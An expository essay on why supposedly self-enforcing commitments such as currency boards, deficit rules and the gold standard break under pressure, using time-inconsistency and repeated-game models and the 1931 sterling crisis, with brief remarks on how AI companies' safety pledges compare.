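# How Supposedly Self-Enforcing Institutional Commitments Have Collapsed Under Pressure

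## What a self-enforcing commitment is

In 1991 Argentina fixed its peso by law at one US dollar and backed the rate with a currency board, a system that issues local money only against foreign reserves. Ocampo's *Dollarization as an Effective Commitment Device* (2024) reports that in 1993 the economist Robert Mundell classed currency boards with other "unabrogable" exchange-rate systems. The government scrapped the board in January 2002, a month after defaulting on its debt.

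Many governments have tried to make self-enforcing promises by tying money to gold, writing deficit limits into constitutions and passing laws that cut spending whenever a target is missed. Companies that build advanced AI models now make safety promises, and some of these rely on similar arrangements, such as published conditions for pausing, trusts with power over the board and proposed agreements that would use hardware to check compliance. What makes a party keep a promise once it would rather break it, and how well has that worked?

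Such an arrangement is usually called a commitment device. It removes a later choice, or makes that choice less attractive, so that someone keeps a promise. The bound party is the government, company or state whose later choices the device limits.

### Why governments and companies bind themselves

Giving up a choice can benefit the bound party only because other people act on their guesses about what that party will do later. A state that lenders trust can borrow, and a government that kidnappers expect never to bargain may face fewer kidnappings. The law professor Daryl Levinson gives both examples in *Parchment and Politics* (2011), and adds that a government that cannot commit to letting mismanaged firms fail encourages mismanagement. A promise's credibility is the degree to which others expect the bound party to keep it.

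England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 is the historical case that scholars cite most. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Crown had struggled to borrow because it could go back on its loans. In their account, the government benefited from limits on its power, because lenders offered more money at lower interest once Parliament controlled the public finances and an independent judiciary protected property. In later work that Levinson cites, David Stasavage argued that lenders' confidence also depended on which coalitions held Parliament.

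A firm can be in the same position. In *Ulises revisitado*, the social scientist Jon Elster describes an employer who would like workers to believe that any layoffs will go by seniority, because workers who feel secure stay longer and produce more. But a firm in trouble will want to dismiss its least productive workers, regardless of seniority. Workers can see this, so they discount the promise and leave more readily, which makes trouble more likely. A union strong enough to insist on seniority would make the promise credible. This gives the firm a reason to want a union, though it will also have to pay the higher wages the union demands.

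### Time inconsistency

The employer's problem is an example of time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out once others have relied on it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the idea its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

Their everyday example is a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds houses there, but once houses are standing, it makes sense to protect them with dams and levees. The government announces that it will build no levees. This would keep people away if they believed it, but they can work out that the government will give in if enough of them build. So they build houses, and the government then builds levees.

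Kydland and Prescott's two-period version shows exactly what goes missing. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) measures how well society does. The public looks ahead, so its first decision depends on the policy it expects later: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Its second decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until the second period and then does what is best will choose π₂ so that

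∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0,

because x₁ has already happened and nothing can alter it. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term represents what people do beforehand because of the policy they expect, such as building houses on the flood plain. Unless that term is zero, the government that waits ends up with a worse result. Kydland and Prescott call the waiting government's policy "consistent", meaning only that the government has no reason to depart from it when the time comes.

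The monetary example concerns inflation and unemployment. In the model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation),

where λ is a positive constant. Take some invented numbers: a natural rate of 5 per cent and a λ of one half. If everyone expects stable prices and the government delivers 4 per cent inflation, unemployment drops to 3 per cent, and a government that cares about jobs will be tempted. Workers and firms know that it will be tempted, so they build inflation into their wages and prices. Expected inflation climbs until a further surprise would cost more than it gained. If that point comes at 4 per cent, people expect 4 per cent and get 4 per cent, and unemployment is back at 5. The country has the inflation and none of the jobs. A government that had no power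 to inflate would have had the same unemployment with stable prices.

*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the pair's Nobel prize, points out that the result follows from rational policymaking whenever people act on expectations. Nobody has to be foolish or dishonest, and the result requires neither a conflict between government and citizens nor an unforeseen shock.

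Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to replace discretion with rules. They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when a government broke them, and slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. Most of the difficulty lies in the exception for emergencies. An escape clause lets a government suspend a rule in stated circumstances, but somebody has to judge whether those circumstances have arrived. Emergencies are also when governments come under the heaviest pressure to drop a commitment.

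The crises also differ from the theory's flood-plain and inflation examples, where the temptation to break the promise exists even in normal times and giving in leaves everyone worse off. In a slump or a war, keeping the promise may have become worse for the whole country than breaking it. A commitment device strong enough to prevent harmful lapses will often block justified changes too, which is why Ocampo describes the debate over adopting the dollar as a trade-off between credibility and flexibility.

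### The strict sense and the loose sense

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1980) used "self-enforcing" strictly. Each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. No outsider rules on violations, assesses damages or imposes penalties. In a book chapter with the same title, Telser (1987) added that a party who discovers a violation can respond only by ending the agreement. For example, a supplier and a shop can trade for years without a written contract. The supplier could pass off one bad batch at full price, but doesn't because the shop's future orders are worth more.

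In the loose sense, a rule is self-enforcing if repealing it would be damaging or legally difficult, whether or not the bound party still wants to comply. A spending limit that only a two-thirds majority can remove is self-enforcing in this sense, even when most legislators have come to hate it. Mundell's "unabrogable" belongs here too, though he granted that governments can change even constitutions and asked for some external constraint as well. Stanley Fischer, a sceptic in the same debate, thought that governments "determined to break legal arrangements can usually do so".

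Most historical commitments that people have called self-enforcing were so only in the loose sense. Deficit limits and spending caps were laws, protected by the difficulty of changing them. The gold standard comes closer to Telser's meaning, because no court could hold member countries to it and a country that left risked losing its lenders' trust.

The collapse of a hard-to-repeal rule therefore shows that the obstacles to repeal were too low or that the government got around them, not that parties abandon arrangements that still benefit every one of them. So the collapse of a currency board would not refute an AI safety scheme that left each company or state better off complying at every point. The failures would be direct evidence against a scheme that was merely hard to undo.

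Under Telser's strict definition, any agreement that breaks was not self-enforcing when it broke. Calling an agreement self-enforcing therefore predicts nothing unless someone specifies in advance which conditions would keep every party willing to continue it.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, 2026), an essay by a political economy professor, applies North and Weingast's test to what Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls Claude's constitution. Under that test, the key players must still have reasons to comply after the bargain is made. The essay argues that Anthropic's document fails because the company writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at will. If that is right, the document is not self-enforcing in the loose sense either, since there is no formal obstacle to changing it.

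### Four binding devices

Governments and companies have used four kinds of commitment device. Reputation binds a party because the people who deal with it will offer it worse terms if it breaks its word. Exit costs are the losses the bound party suffers by abandoning the commitment, and a government can raise them deliberately, for instance by encouraging its citizens to borrow in a foreign currency. Amendment hurdles, such as supermajorities, waiting periods and referendums, make a rule slow or difficult to change legally. Automatic penalties take effect without a fresh decision when the bound party misses a target.

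All four leave the choice in place and change its consequences or its timing. An individual can bind himself more firmly, as in Elster's example of an heir who distrusts himself and buys a certificate that he cannot cash for a year. The bank is outside his control, so he cannot reverse the decision. Elster argues that a whole society has no comparable outside enforcer, apart from international bodies with powers of enforcement such as the International Monetary Fund. A constitution makes change difficult, but people can always act outside it.

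### Who binds whom

The usual image of such a commitment is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The comparison with politics is at least as old as Spinoza, who likened Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to ignore even a royal command if it breaks established law (quoted in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound*, 2000).

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster took the comparison fairly seriously, suggesting that modern democracies bind themselves through institutions such as independent central banks and periodic elections. By 2000 he had largely withdrawn the idea. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credits the change to his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to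 the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly a way for their makers to restrain themselves.

Elster gives his reasons in *Ulises revisitado*, which he calls an essay in self-criticism. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had threatened the assembly with troops in 1789 and had no say in the clause, so the assembly was restraining him rather than itself. Similarly, suppose that 51 per cent of a constitutional assembly favours strong property rights and fears that it will soon be outnumbered. It can use its majority to require 67 per cent for any later change, which binds the minority and the next generation while the majority gives up nothing it wanted. Elster also came to think it obvious that no electorate ever set up elections to restrain itself.

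Even the legend of a commander burning his boats fits Seip's remark. Ocampo quotes Francisco López de Gómara, an early biographer of Hernán Cortés, who wrote that Cortés destroyed his ships to make his men follow him "whether they liked it or not".

Elster does allow real cases of self-binding, such as the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which created a constitutional court that could strike down parliament's own laws. He also distinguishes a rule's purpose from its effect. Requiring two successive parliaments to pass an amendment may guard against time inconsistency even if nobody adopted the requirement for that reason. Still, his revised view changes what to expect in a crisis, because if a rule mainly restrains a government's successors, the people in office at the time may never have wanted it.

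### Why the powerful obey at all

Levinson begins by asking why a popular president with a majority behind him would respect a paper rule that blocks something he thinks vital. Thomas Hobbes held that whoever is bound only to himself is not bound, and James Madison worried that rights on paper would be "parchment barriers". Lawyers usually answer that courts will enforce the rules, but that doesn't explain why people with armies listen to judges.

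Madison's solution was to give power to people whose interests would lead them to defend the constitution. Levinson shows that this works only if those people actually have such interests and their opponents cannot take the power away from them. Economists and political scientists who credit central banks or independent courts with keeping governments honest often overlook the second condition. It failed for the US Federalists, who tried to hold on to the judiciary after losing the election of 1800. The new Republican Congress repealed their Judiciary Act, began impeaching their judges and frightened the Supreme Court into docility.

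Levinson collects reasons why some arrangements do last. Rivals may prefer any settled procedure to an open fight. Parties that expect to take turns in office gain from leaving an independent court or central bank alone. People invest in learning to work within an institution, and groups that benefit from it grow strong enough to defend it. Habit helps as well. The legal scholar Josh Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replied that this list leaves out morality, since some people obey because they feel a duty to accept the community's judgement. Apart from habit and duty, each of these gives people a reason to want to keep a rule that was at first only hard to repeal, which moves the rule towards Telser's strict sense of self-enforcing.

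Levinson also suggests that these forces protect decision-making structures better than they protect particular policies. If so, an exchange rate or a deficit ceiling is among the more fragile things a government can try to make permanent, and a company's promise to pause work on a model is fragile for the same reason. A trust with the power to elect directors is a structure, so it should be more likely to last, provided that the people it restrains cannot rewrite its terms.

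## When a promise is kept and when it breaks

Telser's test compares what a party gains by stopping now with the value of continuing. Economists usually quantify this comparison with a repeated game, a model in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened earlier.

Suppose that breaking a promise brings the bound party a one-time gain, G. From the next period on nobody trusts it, and it loses L in every period, perhaps because lenders charge it more. Distant losses matter less to it than near ones, so let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. A loss one period away then counts as L × d, a loss two periods away as L × d², and so on without end. These terms add up to L × d/(1 − d), and the bound party keeps its promise as long as

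G ≤ L × d/(1 − d).

If L = 2 and d = 0.9, the limit is 18. A gain of 10 is too small to justify breaking the promise, so the promise holds without a court to enforce it. If a crisis raises the gain to 25, the bound party breaks the promise, even though it is no less honest than before and the penalty is the same size.

The weight d can also change, because it depends on the bound party's patience and on the chance that it will still be around to suffer the loss. A government that expects to lose the next election has a lower d, and so does a company that is running out of money. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the limit drops from 18 to 8, and the bound party now takes the gain of 10 that it used to pass up. A bad enough crisis raises G and lowers d at the same time.

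All this assumes that others notice the breach, that the dealings have no known last period and that the punishment never ends. But people often forgive. If lenders trust the bound party again after five periods, the total loss falls from 18 to about 7.4, so a gain of 10 is enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile. Lenders have a motive to forgive because a borrower with a bad record may still pay good interest.

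### Temptation that grows

Some promises become harder to keep every year, even without a crisis. Suppose G starts at 10 and grows by 10 per cent a period. It reaches 17.7 in the seventh period and 19.5 in the eighth, so from the eighth period on, breaking the promise yields more than keeping it forever.

In theory, a promise that everyone knows will fail in the eighth period is worthless from the start, even though the first seven periods seem safe. Others can also work out when it will fail, so they will stop relying on it in the eighth period. The bound party then has nothing to protect in the seventh, because it will lose their trust next period whatever it does, so it takes the 17.7. Others foresee this and stop relying on the promise in the seventh period too, and the same reasoning carries back to the first.

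Real parties seldom know the date so exactly. If the end might come in the eighth period or the twentieth, they still have future trust to lose, and the promise can survive for a while. Early breakdown is familiar in currency markets, though. Obstfeld's *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1986) examines exchange rates that are bound to collapse eventually. Speculators don't wait for the government to run out of foreign reserves, because whoever still holds the local currency on that day takes the loss. They buy up the remaining reserves beforehand, which brings the collapse forward.

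### Raising the cost of exit

A government that doesn't want to rely on its reputation alone can raise the exit cost, K, in other ways. The bound party leaves when the cost of staying, which is what it loses by keeping the commitment under current conditions, is greater than K. The same rule applies to the repeated game, where G is the cost of staying that the bound party escapes and the lost trust is one kind of exit cost.

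Suppose that the loss from staying is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and that K, the loss from leaving, is 60. The bound party leaves 40 per cent of the time and loses 60 when it does. It stays the other 60 per cent of the time and loses 30 on average. Its average loss is therefore 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42.

If K rises to 90, collapse becomes rarer but worse, because the chance of exit falls to 10 per cent and each exit costs 90. The bound party also sits through bad conditions that it would previously have escaped. Its average loss is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 45 = 49.5, which is 7.5 more than before, so the higher exit cost is worthwhile only if the extra credibility is worth more than 7.5. In this example, a higher K always means a higher average loss, up to K = 100, so if the bound party got nothing from being believed, its best exit cost would be zero.

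Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, built a fuller version of this choice for the World Bank. Their policymaker fixes the exchange rate and picks a degree of commitment, c, between 0 and 1. Breaking the commitment costs b × c, where b is a fixed number, so a stronger commitment has a higher exit cost. After the policymaker has chosen, a shock x arrives, which measures how much they now value the boost to output from a surprise devaluation. They devalue when

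x²/(2h) > b × c,

where h measures how much they dislike inflation. The left-hand side is the cost of staying and the right-hand side is K.

Cukierman and colleagues also assume that the public can't tell which of two kinds of policymaker it faces. Dependable policymakers suffer the exit cost if they break a promise, while the others make the same announcement but don't mind breaking it. If the public thinks the two kinds are equally likely, a full commitment lowers the devaluation people expect by only half as much as it lowers the average devaluation a dependable policymaker carries out, though that policymaker still bears the whole exit cost. Strong commitments therefore appeal most to governments that people already trust, and also to those facing a narrow range of shocks. The economists conclude that governments will make strong commitments only once they are unlikely to break them,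 when they might no longer need them.

In this model, when shocks of every size up to some maximum are equally likely, the policymaker does best to commit either fully or not at all. With other distributions of shocks, a partial commitment can be best.

Chile is the economists' main example of a commitment that lasted too long. In June 1979 the government fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar to bring down inflation of more than 35 per cent. Inflation slowed but stayed well above international levels, so Chilean goods kept getting more expensive abroad. By 1981 the current account deficit was around 17 per cent of GDP, and real interest rates had reached 58 per cent, mainly because businesses and households expected a devaluation. The government kept the peg until June 1982, by which time copper prices had dropped sharply and foreign lenders had pulled back. Output fell 14 per cent that year.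 From 1982 to 1985 the central bank lost an average of 10 per cent of GDP a year, largely on subsidised loans to bankrupt financial institutions and on exchange-rate guarantees.

Cukierman and colleagues think that an earlier devaluation in Chile would have done less damage and that the government waited because it expected exit to be so costly. One case can't settle whether they are right. They report that Brazil also held its 1986 exchange-rate freeze too long, until after an election, even though its commitment was weak. Chile's delay did have one benefit, since high inflation did not come back. Exit costs can also grow after a government makes a commitment, as they did in Argentina, where people and firms ran up dollar debts under the currency board.

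### How doubt breaks a promise that trust would have kept

The pressures described so far came from outside, but Chile's interest rates suggest that people's expectation of a devaluation was itself making the fixed rate more painful to keep. When holders of a currency suspect that it will fall, they sell it, and the central bank has to raise interest rates to persuade them to keep it. Higher rates hurt borrowers and destroy jobs, which is worst for a country where unemployment is already high, as it was in Britain when sterling came under attack in 1931.

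Suppose K is 60 again. If people trust the government to keep its fixed rate, the cost of staying is 50, so it stays. If they doubt it, the cost of staying is 80, so it leaves. Either belief proves correct, even though the government, the economy and the exit cost are the same in both cases.

Obstfeld developed this argument over a decade. His *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995) traces the possibility of more than one outcome to the discomfort that speculation causes the government. An earlier paper, *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991), gives a mechanism that works through wages. Workers and firms agree wages a period ahead and build in whatever devaluation they expect. If it doesn't come, real wages turn out too high and employment suffers. In simplified notation, the government's cost of staying is

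m × (q + k + u)²,

where m is a positive constant, q is the devaluation people expect, k is the economy's usual shortfall in jobs and u is the latest shock to employment. Because of the square, doubt does the most harm when things are already bad. With m = 1 and k + u = 2, an expected devaluation of 2 raises the cost of staying from 4 to 16. With k + u = 7, it raises the cost from 49 to 81, which is enough to break a commitment with an exit cost of 60.

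A speculator's best move also depends on what they expect other speculators to do. Suppose the central bank has reserves of 10 and two speculators can each sell 6 worth of its currency. If only one sells, the bank can absorb the sale and the speculator loses the trading costs. If both sell, the bank runs out of reserves and both profit. Chamley (2012) calls a fixed exchange rate "an open invitation to a stag hunt", after the game in which hunters catch the stag only if they all join in.

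A higher exit cost gives some protection. In the example, raising K to 90 would keep the government from leaving, because staying would cost only 80 even with doubt. But suppose that doubt always adds 30 to the cost of staying, and that the cost without doubt can again be anywhere from 0 to 100. With K = 60, the government stays whatever people think if the cost without doubt is below 30, and leaves whatever they think if it is above 60. Between 30 and 60, it leaves only if people doubt it. With K = 90, that range moves to 60 to 90. Certain collapse becomes much rarer, but the chance that the outcome depends on doubt is still 30 per cent.

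Obstfeld found that the damage can be severe even without a collapse. A country may go for years without devaluing but still suffer high real wages, high interest rates and high unemployment because people keep expecting it to devalue. He thought this probably described Italy well at the time. In such cases, an adjustable exchange rate that people don't fully trust is much worse than one the country could never change.

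Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, accepted that doubt alone could bring down a commitment where economic conditions move at random and are not certain to get worse. But he thought the currency crises of the 1990s supported this idea less strongly than some researchers claimed. He argued that it is very hard to tell a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries about the future had already made inevitable. Reserves fall and interest rates rise in much the same way whether speculators attack a currency because they are nervous or because they have correctly worked out that it will fail next year. A government that blames speculators for the end of its commitment therefore hasn't shown that the commitment was sound.

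### When toughness backfires

Raising interest rates in a recession to defend a currency does not necessarily make a government more credible, Allan Drazen and Paul Masson argue in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers* (1994). In most earlier models it did, because it showed that the government would put up with a lot to keep its word. In Drazen and Masson's model, a policymaker keeps the exchange rate fixed in good times, but even a tough one devalues if unemployment gets too high. Predicting a devaluation therefore requires looking at the state of the economy as well as the policymaker's character.

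If unemployment is persistent, today's tough policy leaves more people out of work next year and raises the cost of keeping the promise. In the earlier example, the exit cost was 60 and the cost of staying could fall anywhere from 0 to 100, which gave a 40 per cent chance of exit. If a year of high interest rates shifts that range up by 15, to between 15 and 115, and nothing else changes, the chance of exit rises to 55 per cent. Toughness may also persuade people that the government's exit cost is higher than they had thought, but it lowers the chance of exit they expect only if their estimate of that cost rises by more than 15.

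Drazen and Masson found support for the idea in the gap between French and German interest rates, which widens when investors expect the franc to fall against the mark. Tough policy can backfire in this way only if unemployment lasts. Where unemployment fades quickly, the older view can still hold.

Marcella Mulino extended the argument to currency boards, which many economists had recommended to prevent such crises. In the model in her *Currency Boards, credibilidad y crisis cambiarias* (2003), persistent unemployment can make even a currency board vulnerable. A board's high exit cost lets it withstand more strain than an ordinary fixed rate can, but each bad year reduces how much more it can withstand.

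### Building in a way out

If some departures are justified, a government might do better to plan for them. Obstfeld compared three arrangements for a country hit by shocks to employment. A permanently fixed exchange rate keeps inflation down but leaves the government unable to respond to a slump. Full discretion allows a response, but people then always expect inflation, as Kydland and Prescott had shown. An escape clause that fixes the rate in ordinary conditions and lets the government change it in extreme ones can often work better than either.

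That leaves the problem of who judges when conditions are extreme. Obstfeld's solution was to let the policymaker decide but face a personal penalty for devaluing, such as a loss of political standing. If society sets the penalty at the right level, the policymaker will devalue exactly when the ideal rule would have allowed it. The penalty has to fall on the official and not on the public, as in his example of a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. The scheme works only if people expect the policymaker to behave this way. Otherwise, the self-fulfilling doubt described above can produce a far worse outcome under the same penalty.

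Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, gave a different reason for combining discretion with a simple rule that outsiders can check. They argued that nobody understands the economy well enough to list every emergency in advance, and that waiting to learn about a rare shock before reacting to it can do damage.

Another approach is to delegate the decision but keep the right to take it back. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff suggested delegating monetary policy to a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than most people do. A central banker's speech published by the Bank for International Settlements in April 2026 describes this as a first concrete institutional proposal for curing the inflation problem. Such a banker lowers average inflation but does too little in a severe recession.

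In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed a remedy in which the government can overrule or dismiss the banker, but only at a cost. Suppose that cost is 30. In a mild recession the banker's strictness costs the government 20, so the government leaves the banker alone. In a severe recession strictness would cost the government 50. The banker sees that the government would step in, and eases policy until the cost is down to 30. The banker is therefore strict in ordinary times and flexible in extreme ones, and the government doesn't have to use its power.

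Lohmann's design assumes that both sides can see how bad the shock is and know what the other wants. It also assumes that the penalty for overruling the banker stays fixed. A government that can easily rewrite the central bank's statute can lower that penalty just when it wants to, which is the weakness Levinson found in many independent institutions. If the penalty is too high, the banker need never give way, and Rogoff's problem returns.

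Deficit rules raise a harder version of the same question, because the penalties usually hurt the public as well as the government. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, Halac and Yared (2022) assume a government that cares less about the future than its citizens do and so tends to borrow too much. They also assume that only the government knows how urgently spending is needed, or at least that no rule can take account of that urgency directly. In their model, society can't stop the government from borrowing and can only threaten a penalty, which is limited in size and hurts society too.

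A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Going over the limit brings a benefit of 10 × θ now, where θ is the urgency of the need, and costs 8 in the future. Citizens weight the future at 0.9 and the government weights it at 0.6. Without a penalty, citizens want the extra borrowing when θ is above 0.72, but the government wants it when θ is above 0.48. With a future penalty of 12, the government breaks the limit only when 10 × θ > 0.6 × (8 + 12), which means θ is above 1.2. The penalty stops the wasteful borrowing between 0.48 and 0.72, but it also stops the useful borrowing between 0.72 and 1.2. Above 1.2, the government still breaks the limit and everyone bears the penalty.

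In Halac and Yared's full model, where the government can choose any amount of borrowing, the best rule for a wide range of shock patterns is a deficit limit with no penalty for staying inside it and the largest possible penalty for going over. If penalties can be severe, the government never breaks the limit. If they are weak and very urgent needs are fairly unlikely, the best limit is one that the government breaks when such a need arises, because a limit loose enough to be respected in any crisis would allow too much borrowing the rest of the time. Countries with weak penalties should therefore set looser limits and still expect to break them more often.

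Ninety-two countries had fiscal rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990, and Halac and Yared cite International Monetary Fund figures suggesting that governments comply with the limits only about half the time. Some of those breaches may be what a well-designed rule would produce. Governments break limits more often after bad budget shocks, as the model predicts. They also break them more often where legal and political institutions are weak, which is equally consistent with the model and with a failure of enforcement.

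The 2022 model assumes that somebody will impose the penalty even though it hurts everyone. Citizens in a recession might prefer to let the breach go. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2017) had instead required the punishment to be self-enforcing as well, so that those who carry it out prefer to do so. In their later work on this version, one government follows another, and the punishment for a breach is a period of overborrowing. The limit returns only once borrowing has grown high enough. In that model, a deficit limit can lapse for years and come back without any government having acted against its own interest.

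## Reputation as the enforcer: the gold standard in 1931 and 1933

Countries on the gold standard also suspended their promise for years at a time and then resumed it. Britain stopped exchanging banknotes for gold during the Napoleonic Wars, and in practice did so again during the First World War. Both times it later returned to the old price, although nobody outside the country could have forced it to. Britain left the gold standard in 1931 and never returned. Two years later the United States cancelled a promise to pay in gold printed on its own bonds.

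### How the gold standard worked

A government on the gold standard defined its currency as a fixed weight of gold. Its central bank or treasury bought and sold unlimited amounts of gold at that rate, so anyone could exchange banknotes for gold on demand, which economists call convertibility. In the late 1920s an ounce of gold cost $20.67 in the United States and about £4.25 in Britain, which made a pound worth about $4.86.

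Traders kept the market rate close to that figure. Suppose the pound fell to $4.80, and shipping a pound's worth of gold to New York cost 3 cents. A trader could buy a pound for $4.80, swap it for gold at the Bank of England, sell the gold in New York for $4.86 and keep 3 cents after shipping. Purchases like this pushed the pound back up, but each one took gold out of the Bank.

A central bank that was losing gold had to act before it ran out. The Bank of England's main tool was Bank rate, the interest rate at which it lent to the money market. A higher rate quickly drew in money from abroad. Over a longer period it also reduced borrowing and spending until prices and wages fell and British goods became cheaper for foreigners. Wages fell slowly, so staying on gold meant that firms sold less and cut jobs in the meantime.

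No treaty, court or supervisor enforced any of this. *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1992) attributes compliance mainly to reputation at home. People had come to accept paper money because they could turn it into gold, and a government that broke the link put that trust at risk. Poorer countries also wanted cheap loans from London, and Britain wanted London to remain the centre of world finance. In Sweden, parliament could change the gold laws only by passing the same decision twice, with an election in between.

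Italian interest rates provide some evidence that lenders cared whether a country was on gold. From 1866 to 1883, when Italy was off gold, its long-term government debt paid on average over 2 percentage points more than France's. The gap was close to zero from 1884 to 1894, when Italy was on gold, and went back to about 2 points after Italy left again. After 1902 it fell to half a point, even though Italy had not returned to gold. By then the government was controlling its budget and exchange rate. Lenders apparently rewarded that behaviour even without the formal promise, so it is hard to tell how much the promise itself was worth.

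### The wartime exception

Bordo and Kydland argue that the gold standard contained an escape clause that everyone understood. In a major war, a government could stop converting its currency into gold, print money and borrow heavily. After the war and some time to adjust, it had to return to the old gold price, even if that meant forcing prices down.

By returning to gold at the old price after a war, a government could suspend the gold standard without making its later borrowing more expensive. Suppose it borrows 100 during a war and then returns to gold with its currency worth 20 per cent less. Lenders receive gold worth 80, and in the next war they will want a higher interest rate. If it returns at the old price, they receive the full 100 and will probably lend at a low rate again. A war is also easy for outsiders to recognise, and a government is unlikely to start one just to leave the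 gold standard, which partly solves the problem of who decides when an emergency has arrived.

It is harder to agree on when the emergency has ended. The British government released the Bank of England from its duty to pay gold in February 1797, during a run on the banks and fears of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted until 1821, six years after the war with France ended. The Bank obtained postponements when it was due to resume payment in 1816 and 1818. Bordo and Kydland count these delays as departures from the rule, though they think the eventual return at the old price mattered more. They suggest that the return helped Britain pay for an even larger share of the First World War by borrowing and printing money.

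The United States stopped converting its currency into gold during the Civil War and resumed at the old price of $20.67 an ounce in 1879, after years of political conflict. The law setting the date passed Congress by one vote, and in 1876 the pro-gold candidate, Rutherford Hayes, won the presidency by one electoral vote. One historian thinks a Democratic win would only have changed the date. Even so, the promise held because its supporters kept winning close contests, which is weaker security than if every party had preferred to comply.

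Banking panics led to a more limited exception. In 1847, 1857 and 1866 the British government allowed the Bank of England to issue more notes than its gold legally permitted, but the Bank still paid gold to anyone who asked. It withdrew the extra notes soon afterwards.

Few countries followed the whole rule. Bordo and Kydland call Britain, which followed it continuously from 1821 to 1914, the best example. Italy and Argentina went on and off gold. After the First World War, France returned to gold only in 1928, with the franc worth about a fifth of its old gold value.

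Britain returned to the gold standard in 1925 at the pound's pre-war price. To prepare, the Bank of England had kept money tight since 1920, which pushed down prices and employment. John Maynard Keynes, the best-known critic, argued that the old price was too high.

### Britain leaves, 1931

By the summer of 1931 the world was in a deep slump, and more than a fifth of Britain's insured workers were unemployed. France and the United States were taking in gold without letting it raise their prices, so countries losing gold had to do most of the adjusting. The Bank of England had already needed help from the Federal Reserve and the Bank of France to get through sterling crises in 1927 and 1929.

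The crisis began in Austria, where the largest bank, the Creditanstalt, failed in May 1931. Panic spread to Hungary and Germany. On 15 July, after closing its banks for two days, Germany restricted payments abroad, and gold immediately began to leave London. According to *London Merchant Banks, the Central European Panic, and the Sterling Crisis* (Accominotti 2012), the Bank of England lost about 20 per cent of its gold in two weeks, leaving it with £133 million at the end of July.

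The Bank raised Bank rate on 23 July and again on 30 July, to 4.5 per cent. The next day a government committee under Sir George May forecast a budget deficit of £120 million and called for large spending cuts, including to unemployment benefit. On 1 August the Bank announced that it had borrowed £50 million from the central banks in New York and Paris, but it spent much of this within weeks. The Labour cabinet could not agree on the benefit cuts and resigned on 24 August. Ramsay MacDonald stayed on as prime minister of a cross-party National Government, which borrowed another £80 million from lenders in New York and Paris.

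On 10 September the new government introduced an emergency budget with higher taxes and lower public pay. Five days later sailors of the Atlantic Fleet at Invergordon, in Scotland, protested against their pay cuts by refusing to obey orders. News of a mutiny in the Royal Navy alarmed foreign holders of pounds, and on 18 September the Bank lost more than £15 million in a day. On 21 September Parliament released the Bank from its duty to sell gold.

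The government said more than £200 million had left London since mid-July. The Bank still had roughly as much gold as at the end of July, but Britain now owed £130 million on the two foreign loans. By December the pound had fallen about 30 per cent against the dollar.

### Why the defence failed

The Bank of England kept Bank rate at or below 4.5 per cent in the weeks before Britain left the gold standard. It had raised the rate to 6 per cent in the crises of 1890 and 1906 and to 7 per cent in 1907. Its governor, Montagu Norman, thought in mid-July that saving the pound would take a rate of 7 or 8 per cent. Any explanation of the collapse has to include why the Bank did not raise the rate further.

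*Currency Crisis and Unemployment* (2000), by Barry Eichengreen and Olivier Jeanne, models the authorities as weighing the harm from unemployment against the loss of credibility and of London's position as a financial centre. Prices fall in the slump while wages don't, so employing people becomes more expensive and unemployment rises. Once investors realise that the authorities won't accept the extra job losses that a high Bank rate would bring, their doubt makes the promise to stay on gold harder to keep, as in Obstfeld's models. The estimated probability of devaluation jumps in late summer 1931, but it is negligible in the model without the external shocks of the Depression.

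Bordo (2000), in *Comment on "Currency Crisis and Unemployment"*, doubted that the authorities thought this way. Under the old rule, a country could leave gold because of war but not because of unemployment. He asked what had changed since 1925, when Britain had accepted years of hardship to return to gold. Eichengreen and Jeanne point to the growing power of labour and to universal suffrage, but Bordo wanted more direct evidence that officials had put jobs first. He also found it odd that the Bank waited several months after Britain left gold before easing policy.

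Bordo preferred an explanation based on an overvalued pound and a budget deficit that investors thought incompatible with gold. Higher interest rates would also have made the government's debt more expensive. But he conceded that, unless Eichengreen and Jeanne were right, the reason Bank rate stayed at 4.5 per cent in August and September "seems still to be a mystery".

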